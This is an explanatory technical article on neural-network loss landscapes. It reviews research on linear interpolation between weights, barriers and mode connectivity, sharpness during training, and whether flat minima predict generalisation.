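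The next table gives the percentage of networks whose loss rises somewhere on the line, for classifiers trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Each percentage covers 4 to 24 networks, all of which reached a training loss below 0.1. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic optimiser that uses a small batch of data for each step.

| Training method | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
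|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, no batch normalisation | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| SGD, batch normalisation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Adam, no batch normalisation | 0% | 0% | none trained | none trained |
| Adam, batch normalisation | 17% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

Every network in the bottom row at a learning rate of 0.1 fitted its training data well, although its loss rose somewhere along the line. For classifiers of small colour images, the largest rise averaged 0.016 with SGD and 0.626 with Adam. With SGD and batch normalisation, the loss rose along the line for 54% of the residual networks on CIFAR-10, but for none when each residual block was initialised to pass its input through unchanged.

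High learning rates, Adam and batch normalisation all make the weights travel farther from their starting point, and networks that travelled farther were more likely to show a rise in loss along the straight line. Switching from SGD to Adam partway through training greatly increased the distance travelled but caused no significant spike in the training loss. The optimiser can therefore reach a solution on the far side of such a rise without climbing over it.

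For a single example, the network's output vector z traces a curve as α goes from 0 to 1. Lucas and colleagues also proved that the squared error falls monotonically along this curve if it ends exactly at the target z* and its Gauss length, the total angle through which its direction turns, is less than π/2 radians (90 degrees).

At any point z on the curve, the remaining displacement to the target, z* − z, is the sum of all the later small moves. If the curve turns by less than 90 degrees in total, each later move points within 90 degrees of the current one, and so does their sum. The current move therefore has a positive component toward the target and brings the output closer to it.

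The theorem covers squared error on a single example, while the classifiers' loss is averaged over a whole dataset. In the experiments, the average Gauss length still predicted well which lines had a rise in loss, even when it was far above π/2. The condition depends only on how the outputs change along the line, so a network can satisfy it whether training was quick or long and difficult.

The line also doesn't depend much on where training began, which is more damaging to the original argument. Lucas and colleagues drew lines to one solution from 15 random initialisations, and these behaved like the line from the network's own starting point. For two RoBERTa language models trained on Esperanto text, the loss fell monotonically along the lines from each model's initial weights to both solutions. Training never visited these other starting points on its way to the solution, so smooth lines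 from them can't show how training went.

Monotonic lines also occur outside classification and language modelling. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* reports 60 runs in which small networks learned to solve a differential equation, under two forms of the loss and with initial weights at one, two or five times the usual scale. The loss fell monotonically along all 60 lines.

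### How biases create a plateau

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the long plateaus to the difference between weights and biases. A bias is a number that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input. In the last layer, each class has its own bias, which raises or lowers that class's score on every example.

Take a ReLU network with r layers, biases only in the last one, and initial weights close to zero. At a point α on the line, every weight is about α times its trained value. The signal passes through r layers of weights, so it is multiplied by α^r, but the last layer's bias is multiplied only by α. The score of class i is then approximately

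α^r sᵢ(x) + αbᵢ,

where sᵢ(x) is the signal for class i in the trained network and bᵢ is its bias. While α is small, α^r is much smaller than α, and the class with the largest bias wins on every input. With K equally common classes, accuracy stays at 1/K.

Suppose the correct class has a signal of 10 and the other nine have none, and one of those nine has a bias of 1 while all other biases are zero. The network predicts the correct class only when 10α^r is greater than α, which means α must be above about 0.32 for three layers, 0.77 for ten and 0.89 for twenty. The table shows the ten-layer network.

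| α | Score of the correct class | Score of the class with the bias | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with no biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0.25 | wrong | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | wrong | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 | wrong | 1.91 | 1.81 |
| 0.9 | 3.49 | 0.9 | right | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | right | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

Without the bias, the correct class would have the highest score at every α above zero, so the error would have no plateau. The loss would still have one, because depth and small initial weights keep the signal too weak to make the network confident until late on the line.

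The biases differ even when every class has the same number of examples, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the order in which the network learns the classes. Gradient descent lowers a class's bias when the network's average predicted probability for that class is above the class's share of the examples, and raises it when the average is below. Suppose a network with ten classes has learned to recognise cats but assigns each class a probability of 0.1 on every other image. Its average probability for cats is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is above their share of 0.1, so the bias for cats falls. The average for each of the other classes is 0.09, so their biases rise. The class that the network learns last tends to end up with the largest bias, and Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified network.

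They tested the account on a ten-layer MNIST network and on VGG-16 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-100. Removing all biases from the networks greatly shortened or eliminated the error plateau, while the loss curves stayed similar. In another experiment they changed only the path between the start and end networks, multiplying the biases after layer h by α^h so that they grew in step with the signal. This also shortened the error plateau considerably. Both paths joined the same two networks, so the plateau can't have been a sign of how hard it was to train from one to the other.

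Deeper networks and smaller initial weights gave longer plateaus, as the formula predicts, and training succeeded in every case. However, the proof requires small initial weights, while a plateau also appeared on CIFAR-100 with weights of the usual size. The biases also sometimes didn't follow the order of learning. Batch normalisation removes the scale of the signal, so networks that use it need a separate analysis.

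Wang and colleagues also constructed two functions for which the shape of the line does not reflect how hard the function is to minimise. Minimising the first is NP-hard, meaning no known efficient method works in general, yet its values along the straight line from a suitable starting point to the minimum form a convex curve that falls all the way.

The second function is a circular valley around a central hill, with the valley floor sloping gently down to the minimum at (0, −1). From the point (0.87, 0.5) on the floor, where the loss is −0.83, gradient descent with small steps simply follows the valley round to the minimum, where the loss is −1.33. The straight line cuts across the side of the hill, and at its midpoint the loss is −0.51. (They say that this works from every starting point except the centre, but a start directly above the centre leads to a saddle at (0, 1).)

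### Barriers and final accuracy

Vlaar and Frankle tested the inference more broadly by varying the data, initialisation, optimiser and architecture to see how the loss along the line and the network's final performance changed. They also used lines to study the role of individual layers and other parts of the network. If a barrier were a sign of difficult training, changes that raised barriers should have lowered accuracy.

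They found no such pattern. Some layers were more sensitive than others to the choice of initialisation, but the shape of the line was "not indicative of the changes in test accuracy". They conclude that whether there is a barrier doesn't necessarily relate to the success of optimisation.

These results are strong evidence against using the loss along the line to judge a network's final performance. They are weaker evidence on whether the line reflects how easy training was, because test accuracy also depends on how well the network generalises. A network trained on less data, for instance, has fewer examples to fit, so it may reach a low training loss sooner and still do worse on new images.

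Frankle measured the loss on test data in 2020. Near the end of the line, the test loss can rise while the training loss continues to fall, because the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Such a bump is not an obstacle to training.

The table from Lucas and colleagues is better evidence about ease of training, because every network in it reached the same low training loss. But whether a network reaches a threshold is a crude measure of ease. A more direct test would compare the loss along the line with the number of updates each network needs to reach a fixed training loss, and with the range of learning rates that let it reach that loss.

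Researchers still use lines between checkpoints to explain training speed. *In Search of a Data Transformation That Accelerates Neural Field Training* (2023) finds that shuffling an image's pixels can speed up the training of a network that memorises it. The paper plots the line between the weights where a network first reaches a quality of 30 decibels and those where it reaches 50. On average, quality along this line fell as low as 28.3 decibels for shuffled images and 15.3 for the originals, and the latter corresponds to an error about 30 times as large as at the start of the line. On the line from the initial weights to 30 decibels, however, the surface was rougher for the shuffled images. The smooth later stretch is consistent with the faster training, but a line alone can't show that it was the cause.

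### Barriers between two trained models

Researchers measure the loss along a line between two trained models to test whether the models lie in the same low-loss region. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) uses Shivagunde and colleagues' definition of a barrier, which is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its two ends.

This definition assumes that the two models, A and B, have similar losses. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) instead subtracts (1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B) from the loss at each point before taking the maximum. If the loss rises in a straight line from 0.1 at A to 0.5 at B, the first definition gives a barrier of 0.2 and the second gives zero. Researchers measure the loss only at a limited number of points, so the true barrier may be higher than the reported one.

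If the barrier is close to zero on a fine grid, every mixture of the two models along the line works about as well as the models themselves, which is useful to know when merging models by averaging their weights. A high barrier rules out only the straight path, and a curved path of low loss may still connect the models. In the differential-equation experiments, two solutions had a high barrier on the straight line between them, but a curve with a single adjustable control point joined them with almost no change in loss.

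Two models can have a barrier between them even when they compute the same function. Consider a network with two hidden ReLU neurons whose incoming weights are 1 and −1 and whose outgoing weights are both 1. It computes the absolute value of its input. Swapping the neurons gives incoming weights of −1 and 1 and leaves the function unchanged, but halfway between the two versions both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. A layer of 512 neurons can be permuted in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways without changing the function. Entezari, Saukh and Neyshabur (2022), in *The role of permutation invariance in linear mode connectivity of neural networks*, investigated how much of the barrier between separately trained networks comes from these permutations.

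According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), barrier-free lines usually occur when the models share the early part of their training or when the neurons of one model have first been reordered to match the other's. The previous section's barriers of 2 to 8 between language models trained by different methods were measured without this reordering. They show that averaging those models directly would fail, but not that the methods find fundamentally different solutions.

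In the shared-training experiment, the clearest use of barriers, researchers copy a network partway through training, train the two copies on the same data in different orders, and measure the barrier between the results. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this barrier as a measure of how stable the outcome is to the noise of SGD. Copies that split early end up with a barrier between them, but if they split late enough, the loss stays low along the line between them. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) puts the usual turning point at around 10% of training, and *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same pattern in ResNet-20 and ResNet-110. The experiment can show when a run settles into one region, but it doesn't measure how hard the training was, since the copies can train well whether or not there is a barrier between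 them.

Matching neurons works best in wide networks. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths, paired them up, and reordered the neurons of one network in each pair to match the other's. Large barriers remained at one and two times the standard width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* finds that extra width can be enough for the merged model to perform as well as the originals without any reordering.

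Kiss and colleagues also found that, in matched pairs at 16 times the standard width, moving one network a tenth of the way toward its partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Moving it the same fraction toward an unmatched partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving it that fraction toward a random point at the same distance changed accuracy by only 0.002 points. The gain is small but consistent, and it grew to about 1.5 points in networks with 95% of their weights pruned. The direction toward another trained solution therefore contains information that random slices and a single barrier height both leave out.

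For transformers, reordering neurons is not enough, because attention layers have the additional symmetries described earlier. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) removes many of these symmetries from pairs of language models, but a straight line between them still has a noticeable barrier. Replacing the line with two straight segments that meet at a trainable point lowers the barrier considerably. The paper also proves that in narrow enough networks, different optimisers can reach zero-loss regions that no low-loss path connects. A barrier on a straight line therefore doesn't show whether two solutions are disconnected in this way or whether a path with one bend would avoid the barrier.

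## Can a slice tell whether a network will train well?

A slice can show how large a step an optimiser can take from one point before the loss rises. It is much weaker evidence about whether the whole training run will go well. Networks that are hard to train often have irregular surfaces around their final weights, but some networks with rough or sharp surfaces train quickly. The flatness of a slice also depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the weights.

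### Networks with and without skip connections

The best-known evidence linking rough loss surfaces to difficult training comes from Li and colleagues, who trained image classifiers with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, each with and without skip connections. They then plotted the loss around each network's final weights along two random filter-normalised directions.

| Layers | With skip connections | Without skip connections |
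|---|---|---|
| 20 | smooth, nearly convex | smooth, nearly convex |
| 56 | smooth, nearly convex | large irregular regions, with extremely high loss in some directions |
| 110 | smooth, with a low-loss region about as wide as for 20 layers | more irregular still, and very steep in every direction plotted |

Training difficulty followed the same pattern. The 56-layer network without skip connections needed a starting learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value, and SGD failed to train a 156-layer version even at very low learning rates. When Li and colleagues gave the 56-layer network two to eight times as many filters per layer, the irregular regions disappeared.

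"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" explains the pattern by where training begins. Each plot has a smooth central region of low loss, surrounded by an irregular region of high loss. In the networks that train easily, the smooth region extends up to a loss of 4 or more, while an untrained network with standard initial weights has a loss below 2.5. Training would therefore probably start inside the smooth region and never enter the irregular one. In the deep networks without skip connections, the smooth region ends at a lower loss, so training may start in the irregular region, where the gradient is little help in choosing a direction.

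Li and colleagues mapped the ratio of the smallest Hessian eigenvalue to the largest. The map agreed with the plots, showing relatively large negative eigenvalues only where the surface looked irregular.

However, the ratio is a poor guide to how hard a network is to train. At the final weights, Böttcher and Wheeler's eigenvalues give a ratio of 0.08% for the 56-layer network without skip connections and 0.33% for the same network with them, so the network that is harder to train looks closer to convex. Its ratio is smaller because its top eigenvalue is 10,000 times as large as the other network's, while its most negative eigenvalue is only 2,400 times as large in magnitude.

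### What a plot around the finished network leaves out

These plots show the loss around weights that training has already reached, but trainability depends on the path training takes to reach them. The 156-layer network is the clearest example of failed training, and it has no solution on which to centre a plot.

The explanation based on the initial loss compares only heights on the loss surface, and two networks at the same height can lie in very different parts of it. An untrained ten-class network has a loss near 2.30 because it gives every class about the same probability. A trained network with shifted weights can have the same average loss because it is confidently right on 77% of the images and confidently wrong, with a loss of 10, on the other 23%. The height at which the smooth region ends therefore doesn't establish whether training starts inside that region.

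Random directions also miss almost all of the movement during training, as Li and colleagues found when they plotted training paths along them. They give the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions as √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.0009 for ResNet-56, so the directions are nearly orthogonal. The first two principal components of the saved checkpoints, by contrast, captured 40% to 90% of the variation in a path. They suggest that two directions are enough because the path lies in a large, nearly convex region. But a long random walk on a flat loss surface would look similar, since in high dimensions its first two principal components capture about 76% of its variation.

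The 56-layer network without skip connections also had a tenth of the learning rate of the version with them, so part of its sharpness may come from the rate and not the architecture. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) named the edge of stability, where the top eigenvalue stays near 2/η during gradient descent on the full training set (η is the learning rate). With SGD the top eigenvalue doesn't settle at a fixed value, but lower learning rates still tend to give higher top eigenvalues. Training both versions at 0.01 would separate the effects of learning rate and architecture.

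### Batch normalisation and the loss along the gradient

Taking slices during training avoids the problem of looking only at the end. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) used such slices in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* to explain why batch normalisation speeds up training. They tested the usual explanation, that it keeps the distribution of each layer's inputs stable, by adding random, constantly changing noise after the normalisation layers. This made the distributions less stable than in a network without batch normalisation, but the network still trained almost as well as a batch-normalised one without the noise.

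They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss surface smoother. They trained a VGG-style classifier on CIFAR-10 with and without it. At each training step they moved along the gradient direction, by up to 0.4 times the gradient, and measured:

- the range of the loss along the way
- how far the gradient moved from its starting value
- the "effective smoothness", which is the largest change in the gradient divided by the distance moved (lower values mean a smoother surface)

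Batch normalisation improved all three. Early in training, the loss of the network without it varied very widely along the gradient, and that network's gradient changed by nearly a hundred times as much as the batch-normalised network's.

The range of the loss is hard to interpret because it also depends on the length of the gradient. On a quadratic surface with the same curvature, a gradient three times as long makes the loss change nine times as much over a gradient step. Effective smoothness avoids this by dividing by the distance moved.

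Santurkar and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the gradient with respect to a layer's outputs when batch normalisation follows that layer. The gradient's squared length is at most (γ/σ)² times the quantity left after subtracting two non-negative terms from its squared length without batch normalisation. Here σ is the standard deviation of the layer's outputs and γ is the learned scale. The bound guarantees a shorter gradient only if γ is no larger than σ, though they observe that σ tends to be large in practice. The proof compares two networks with identical weights, but separately trained networks soon have different weights.

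Cohen and colleagues dispute that batch normalisation makes the surface smoother along the training path. They trained small convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. With and without batch normalisation, effective smoothness stayed near zero at first, then jumped to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and remained there. They point out that in Santurkar and colleagues' plot it hovers around 20 for both networks, which equals 2/η at the learning rate of 0.1. Batch normalisation still made training faster at every learning rate they compared.

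Much of the dispute arises because the teams measured over different distances. On a 25-layer linear network, Santurkar and colleagues had found a much smoother surface with batch normalisation, but they had measured over a distance 30 times the length of a training step. Cohen and colleagues reproduced that result, then measured over a single step and found no difference. The surface beyond the next step doesn't affect training at the current learning rate. But it may affect whether a much higher rate would work, and Cohen and colleagues say this could be why batch normalisation allows larger steps. Judging which learning rates a network can tolerate therefore requires a slice along the gradient that extends as far as the largest step being considered.

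*Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) offers indirect evidence that batch normalisation smooths the loss surface. It describes trying to train classifiers of clothing images so that the loss over a plane would match a random 30-by-30 pattern of black and white squares. This was much harder with batch normalisation, which suggests that such jagged patterns are rarer on the loss surfaces of networks that use it. But batch normalisation didn't fit well with how the experiment defined the plane and needed a workaround, so the method may account for some of the difficulty.

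### Warmup in language models

Language-model training usually begins with warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually to its peak. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, argue that warmup is necessary because the loss surface is sharp at first and becomes flatter. They trained LLaMA-type models of 93 and 170 million parameters with a warmup of only 16 updates. At every peak learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.008, the loss stopped falling for a while near the end of warmup, and higher peak rates caused larger loss spikes.

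For each model size, they then examined the run with a peak of about 0.001. The Hessian's largest eigenvalues started high and fell steeply, while slices along a random direction steadily widened.

Zhou and colleagues used the same unscaled Gaussian vector at every checkpoint, so the slices alone don't show that the models became less sensitive to relative changes in their weights. As with batch-normalised filters, doubling the weights could cut the curvature of the slice to a quarter without changing the output. Zhou and colleagues cite Li and colleagues for the reliability of random slices, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing unscaled ones.

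Growth of about that size is plausible. With these Adam settings, one update moves a weight by at most about the learning rate. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, and take 1,000 steps of 0.001 with random signs, their standard deviation rises to 0.037. That could reduce the curvature by a factor of 3.5. Zhou and colleagues don't report the size of the weights, so it isn't clear how much of the widening is due to their growth.

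The eigenvalue measurements don't depend on the random vector, but they do depend on weight size, as the slices do, so they can't rule out growing weights as the cause. This matters less for warmup than for a comparison of two finished networks, because lower curvature lets the optimiser take longer steps without overshooting even if larger weights caused it.

A more important gap is that Zhou and colleagues plot the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, although their own stability analysis states that Adam's step limit depends on a rescaled one. Kalra and colleagues partly fill this gap, since they found that the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian also fell during warmup in their model of about 100 million parameters.

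The warmup experiments don't rely on slices. For peak learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.004, the warmup length that gave the best validation loss grew in proportion to the peak. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise using a longer warmup with a higher peak. At a peak of 0.008, however, the best length stayed at 1,024 updates instead of doubling to 2,048.

Falling sharpness can produce this rule, depending on how it falls. In a linear warmup of T updates to a peak of η_max, the learning rate at update t is η_max·t/T. Suppose the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian is c/t for a constant c, so that the step limit is 2t/c. The learning rate then stays below the limit as long as η_max/T is below 2/c, so doubling the peak requires doubling the warmup. If the eigenvalue instead levels off at a value λ, no warmup is long enough to make a peak above 2/λ stable.

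Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show that a short warmup causes instability. High curvature is a plausible reason, but it may not be the only one. They also saw spikes and plateaus with Muon, a different optimiser, and take this as evidence that Adam isn't the cause. But Muon uses momentum too, and earlier work they cite links the need for warmup to momentum and to correlated gradients.

### Does sharpness rise or fall during training?

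The claim that the surface becomes flatter seems to contradict Cohen and colleagues, who found that gradient descent strongly tends to increase the top eigenvalue. When they trained a VGG image classifier with extremely small steps, the top eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

| Study | Measure | Optimiser and phase | Models | Change in sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | top eigenvalue | full-batch gradient descent, all of training | image classifiers | sometimes a brief dip, then a rise to about 2/η |
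| Zhou and colleagues | top eigenvalues and random slices | mostly Adam with large batches, early training | language models, 93 to 530 million parameters | steep fall |
| Kalra and colleagues | critical sharpness | Adam, nearly all of training | language model, 7 billion parameters | quick fall, then a long rise |

Part of the difference comes from when the measurements start. Zhou and colleagues note that sharpness is extremely low at initialisation and jumps with the first update, but their curves begin after that update. A complete curve would rise, then fall and, if the 7-billion-parameter model is typical, rise again for the rest of training. The brief dips that Cohen and colleagues saw may be a small version of the same fall.

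The learning rate may explain much of the rest. If the top eigenvalue starts below the step limit of 2/η, training can increase it until it reaches the limit. If it starts above the limit, the steps overshoot, and a run that recovers is likely to end up in a flatter region. If this is right, the top eigenvalue approached the limit from below in the image classifiers and from above in the language models. Training a language model at a very low constant learning rate would test this, because the early fall in the top eigenvalue should mostly disappear.

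Cohen and colleagues found that with cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops at the very end of training as the margins grow, so it can both rise and fall within a single run.

Rising sharpness is not a sign of bad training. In one of Cohen and colleagues' networks, training took 3,700 updates with a learning rate low enough to keep sharpness under the limit. With a higher rate, it took only 1,000, although the loss repeatedly rose and fell.

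A wider slice is not a sign of good training either. After 20,480 updates, Zhou and colleagues' models had wider slices if they had trained with smaller batches, but they also had a higher loss. (The largest batches used 16 times as much data as the smallest.) Zhou and colleagues attribute both effects to gradient noise. In their theory, late training favours regions with a low value of

L + ½τ ln(det H),

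where L is the loss at the minimum, det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. More noise therefore puts more weight on flatness and less on low loss. As a test, they reduced that quotient sixteenfold in three ways: by cutting the learning rate, by enlarging the batch, and by doing some of each. The three loss curves were nearly identical.

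### Rough surfaces and real training trouble

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted the reward around trained agents in 27 standard tasks, along filter-normalised random directions. Tasks that researchers consider easy mostly had broad, smooth peaks, while tasks with rare rewards often had flat or noisy surfaces.

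One exception was a simple task in which the agent drives a car up a hill. Its surface was spiky, although the agent needed only 20,000 training steps, a tenth of the number for the next shortest task. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the short training may have caused the spikes, in which case they don't show that the task was hard.

Slices along the gradient predicted drops in reward during training, but only for one of two algorithms. On some of these slices, the reward dropped sharply after a short distance, which Sullivan and colleagues call a cliff. They picked 12 checkpoints with a cliff ahead and 12 without, and trained briefly from each under eight combinations of settings. With the algorithm A2C, the average reward fell at the cliff checkpoints under all eight combinations, by 0.3% to 8.5%, and rose at the other checkpoints under seven of them.

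With PPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour, the average reward at the cliff checkpoints changed by no more than 0.2%. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cliffs affect PPO less. But PPO's reward changed by no more than 0.4% at the other checkpoints either, so it may have avoided the cliffs because its updates were very small.

A loss surface can also look rough because of how the loss is computed. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* covers two loss functions for the same differential equation, one based on energy and one on the squared error in the equation. Around the trained networks, random planes looked smooth and convex for both, even though the top eigenvalue had risen throughout training. When the paper's code drew 100 new random points to compute the loss at each position on the plot, the squared-error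 surface kept its bowl shape, but the energy surface looked like pure noise, because the quantity averaged in the energy loss has about 100,000 times the variance. Training had found both solutions using a fixed grid of points, so the noisy plot is not evidence that this training had trouble.

The network that trains more easily can also have a sharp loss surface. In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) trained GPT-2, a language model, to classify CIFAR-10 images, starting either from random weights or from weights pre-trained on text. The pre-trained network learned faster despite its sharp surface. When they replaced all the labels with random ones, it fitted 93.9% of the training images, compared with 34.2% for the network that started from random weights.

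Yet the trace of the pre-trained network's Hessian was about 305,000, compared with 21,000 for the other network, and a larger share of its eigenvalues was negative. Luo and Shen suggest that the pre-trained network starts near a saddle point that is easy to leave. Predicting from mean curvature which network would train more easily would have given the wrong answer.

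## Does a flatter slice mean better generalisation?

A flatter slice is weak evidence that a network will do well on new data. Among small image classifiers trained with different settings, the flatter ones tend to have a smaller gap between training and test performance. Among transformers, this tendency mostly disappears and sometimes reverses. Flatness is a better guide to how much of its existing ability a language model loses when its weights change, for example during fine-tuning.

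### Flat minima take fewer bits to describe

The oldest argument linking flatness to better generalisation comes from Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s. If small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, one can store the weights at low precision, which gives the network a short description. A short description can hold few details of individual training examples, so if the network still fits its training data, it has probably learned patterns that new examples share.

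This can be made exact. Suppose someone fixes a code for networks before seeing the data, and the trained network takes b bits in that code. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data is then above its training error rate by at most

√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)),

where m is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples the limit drops below 1, the highest possible error rate, only if b is under about 144,000. For a network with a million weights, that is 0.14 bits per weight.

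Curvature determines how many bits it takes to store the weights. Suppose we let rounding raise the loss by ε, split equally among the n eigenvectors of the Hessian. The weights can then be off by √(2ε/(nλ)) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, and dividing λ by four doubles this tolerance and saves one bit. The total number of bits therefore depends on the product of the eigenvalues, as does the volume of the low-loss region, while a random slice measures their average.

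Mean curvature can be a poor guide to the number of bits needed. In the earlier example with ten eigenvalues of 100 and 999,990 of 0.001, lowering the ten large eigenvalues to 0.001 halves the mean curvature but saves only 83 bits. Halving all the small eigenvalues instead lowers the mean curvature by only a quarter but saves about 500,000 bits. The rescaling problem also affects this argument, because rescaled copies of a network compute the same function but can need different precision.

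### What a PAC-Bayes bound charges for

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") applies to a cloud of noisy copies of the trained network. Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior, which is a distribution over weights. Take Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around the initial weights θ₀ as the prior, and the same amount of noise around the trained weights θ as the cloud. For a σ fixed in advance, one common form of the bound is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

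average test error of the noisy copies ≤ T + R + √((|θ − θ₀|²/(2σ²) + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)).

T is the training error of the network without noise, and R is the average rise in training error when the noise is added.

If random slices plot the training error rate along Gaussian directions, the average of f(σ) − f(0) over many slices estimates R. A cross-entropy slice is only a rough substitute, because the bound requires a loss between 0 and 1.

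The slice leaves out the last term, which depends on how far training moved the weights and on the number of examples. This is often by far the larger term. If a million weights each moved by 0.05, there are 50,000 examples and the noise is 0.01 per weight, the term is about 11 and the bound is useless. The term drops below 1 only when the noise exceeds 0.11 per weight, which is over twice the distance each weight moved in training, and few networks would still work with that much noise.

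A flatter network tolerates a larger σ, which shrinks the last term of the bound. But two networks with identical slices can have very different bounds if one ended training farther from its initial weights. If the prior is centred on zero instead of the initial weights, |θ − θ₀| becomes |θ|, and the term depends on the size of the noise relative to the weights, which is close to what a filter-normalised slice measures.

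*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds below 1 in 2017 by letting the amount of noise differ between weights and optimising those amounts. But even a correct and fairly tight bound is only an upper limit, so a network with a worse bound can still have a lower test error. Experiments are therefore needed to settle whether flatness predicts generalisation.

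### Two thousand small image classifiers

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest such experiment. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. The combinations gave 2,187 convolutional networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10 until the cross-entropy reached 0.01, discarding any that did not reach it. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. Without a common stopping point, the training loss itself would help to predict the gap between training and test error.

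They first folded each network's batch-normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights so that arbitrary filter lengths could not distort the result. They then found the largest disturbance of the weights that kept the training error at or below 10%, both for random noise and for the worst-case direction, with and without scaling the disturbance to the size of each weight.

The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and the generalisation gap. A positive value means networks with a higher score on the measure tend to have a larger gap. For the last column, τ is computed within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then averaged over all the groups and settings.

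| Measure | τ, all networks | τ, one setting changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness under random noise, scaled to each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, unscaled noise | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Bound based on each layer's largest singular value | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| The true gap, blurred by noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

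The measure in the second row is the closest to a random slice. Ignoring ties, its τ of 0.365 means that it ranks 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The worst-case measure ranks 74% correctly. Sharpness therefore helps predict how well these networks generalise, and sharpness in the worst-case direction predicts it better than sharpness in random directions. The fifth row shows that even when a generalisation bound gets stronger as some quantity falls, networks with less of that quantity don't necessarily generalise better.

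The last column helps identify measures that only detect one setting. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based on a network's depth and otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362 over all the networks, almost the same as the random-noise measure, but only 0.11 when one setting is changed at a time. The random-noise measure still has a τ of 0.315 in that case, so it responds to more than depth.

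An average can still hide failures. The random-noise measure had a τ of 0.896 when only depth changed, but 0.147 when only weight decay changed and −0.215 when only dropout changed. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* reports that Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020 that averages can obscure where a measure fails, and that one should instead ask how robust it is across different conditions. By that standard, the random-noise measure fails because its τ is negative for dropout, even though it is high for depth.

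### Larger datasets and transformers

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* moved the test to newer models. It uses adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight change in proportion to its own size. For small random changes of relative size ρ, the average rise in loss is about

½ρ²(H₁₁w₁² + … + Hₙₙwₙ²),

where wᵢ is the i-th weight and Hᵢᵢ is the matching diagonal entry of the Hessian. A slice with its direction scaled weight by weight estimates this sum. The main results use a worst-case version, in which an optimiser searches for the most damaging change.

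The researchers compared only networks with the same architecture, because different architectures have different loss surfaces. They also repeated each measurement after dividing every example's class scores by their standard deviation, which removes most of the effect of confidence.

| Models | What differed between them | Sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | data augmentation, weight decay, dropout, final learning rate | correlation near zero or negative |
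| 72 versions of CLIP, mostly fine-tuned on ImageNet | learning rate, length of training, augmentation and others | no useful link on ImageNet; negative on altered images |
| 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs | random seed only | correlation never above 0.04 |
| Up to 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | learning rate, augmentation, strength of SAM | strong within groups; 0.30 or −0.36 over all of them |
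| Up to 200 small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | the same | no strong positive link even within groups; as low as −0.68 overall |

(CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. A "group" in the last two rows is a set of networks trained with the same kinds of data augmentation.)

A negative correlation means that the sharper models made fewer mistakes. This pattern was most consistent for CLIP on altered images, such as sketches and artistic renderings of the same objects. The BERT copies differed greatly on unfamiliar sentences. On one type of trick question their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, yet sharpness did not predict which copies would do well.

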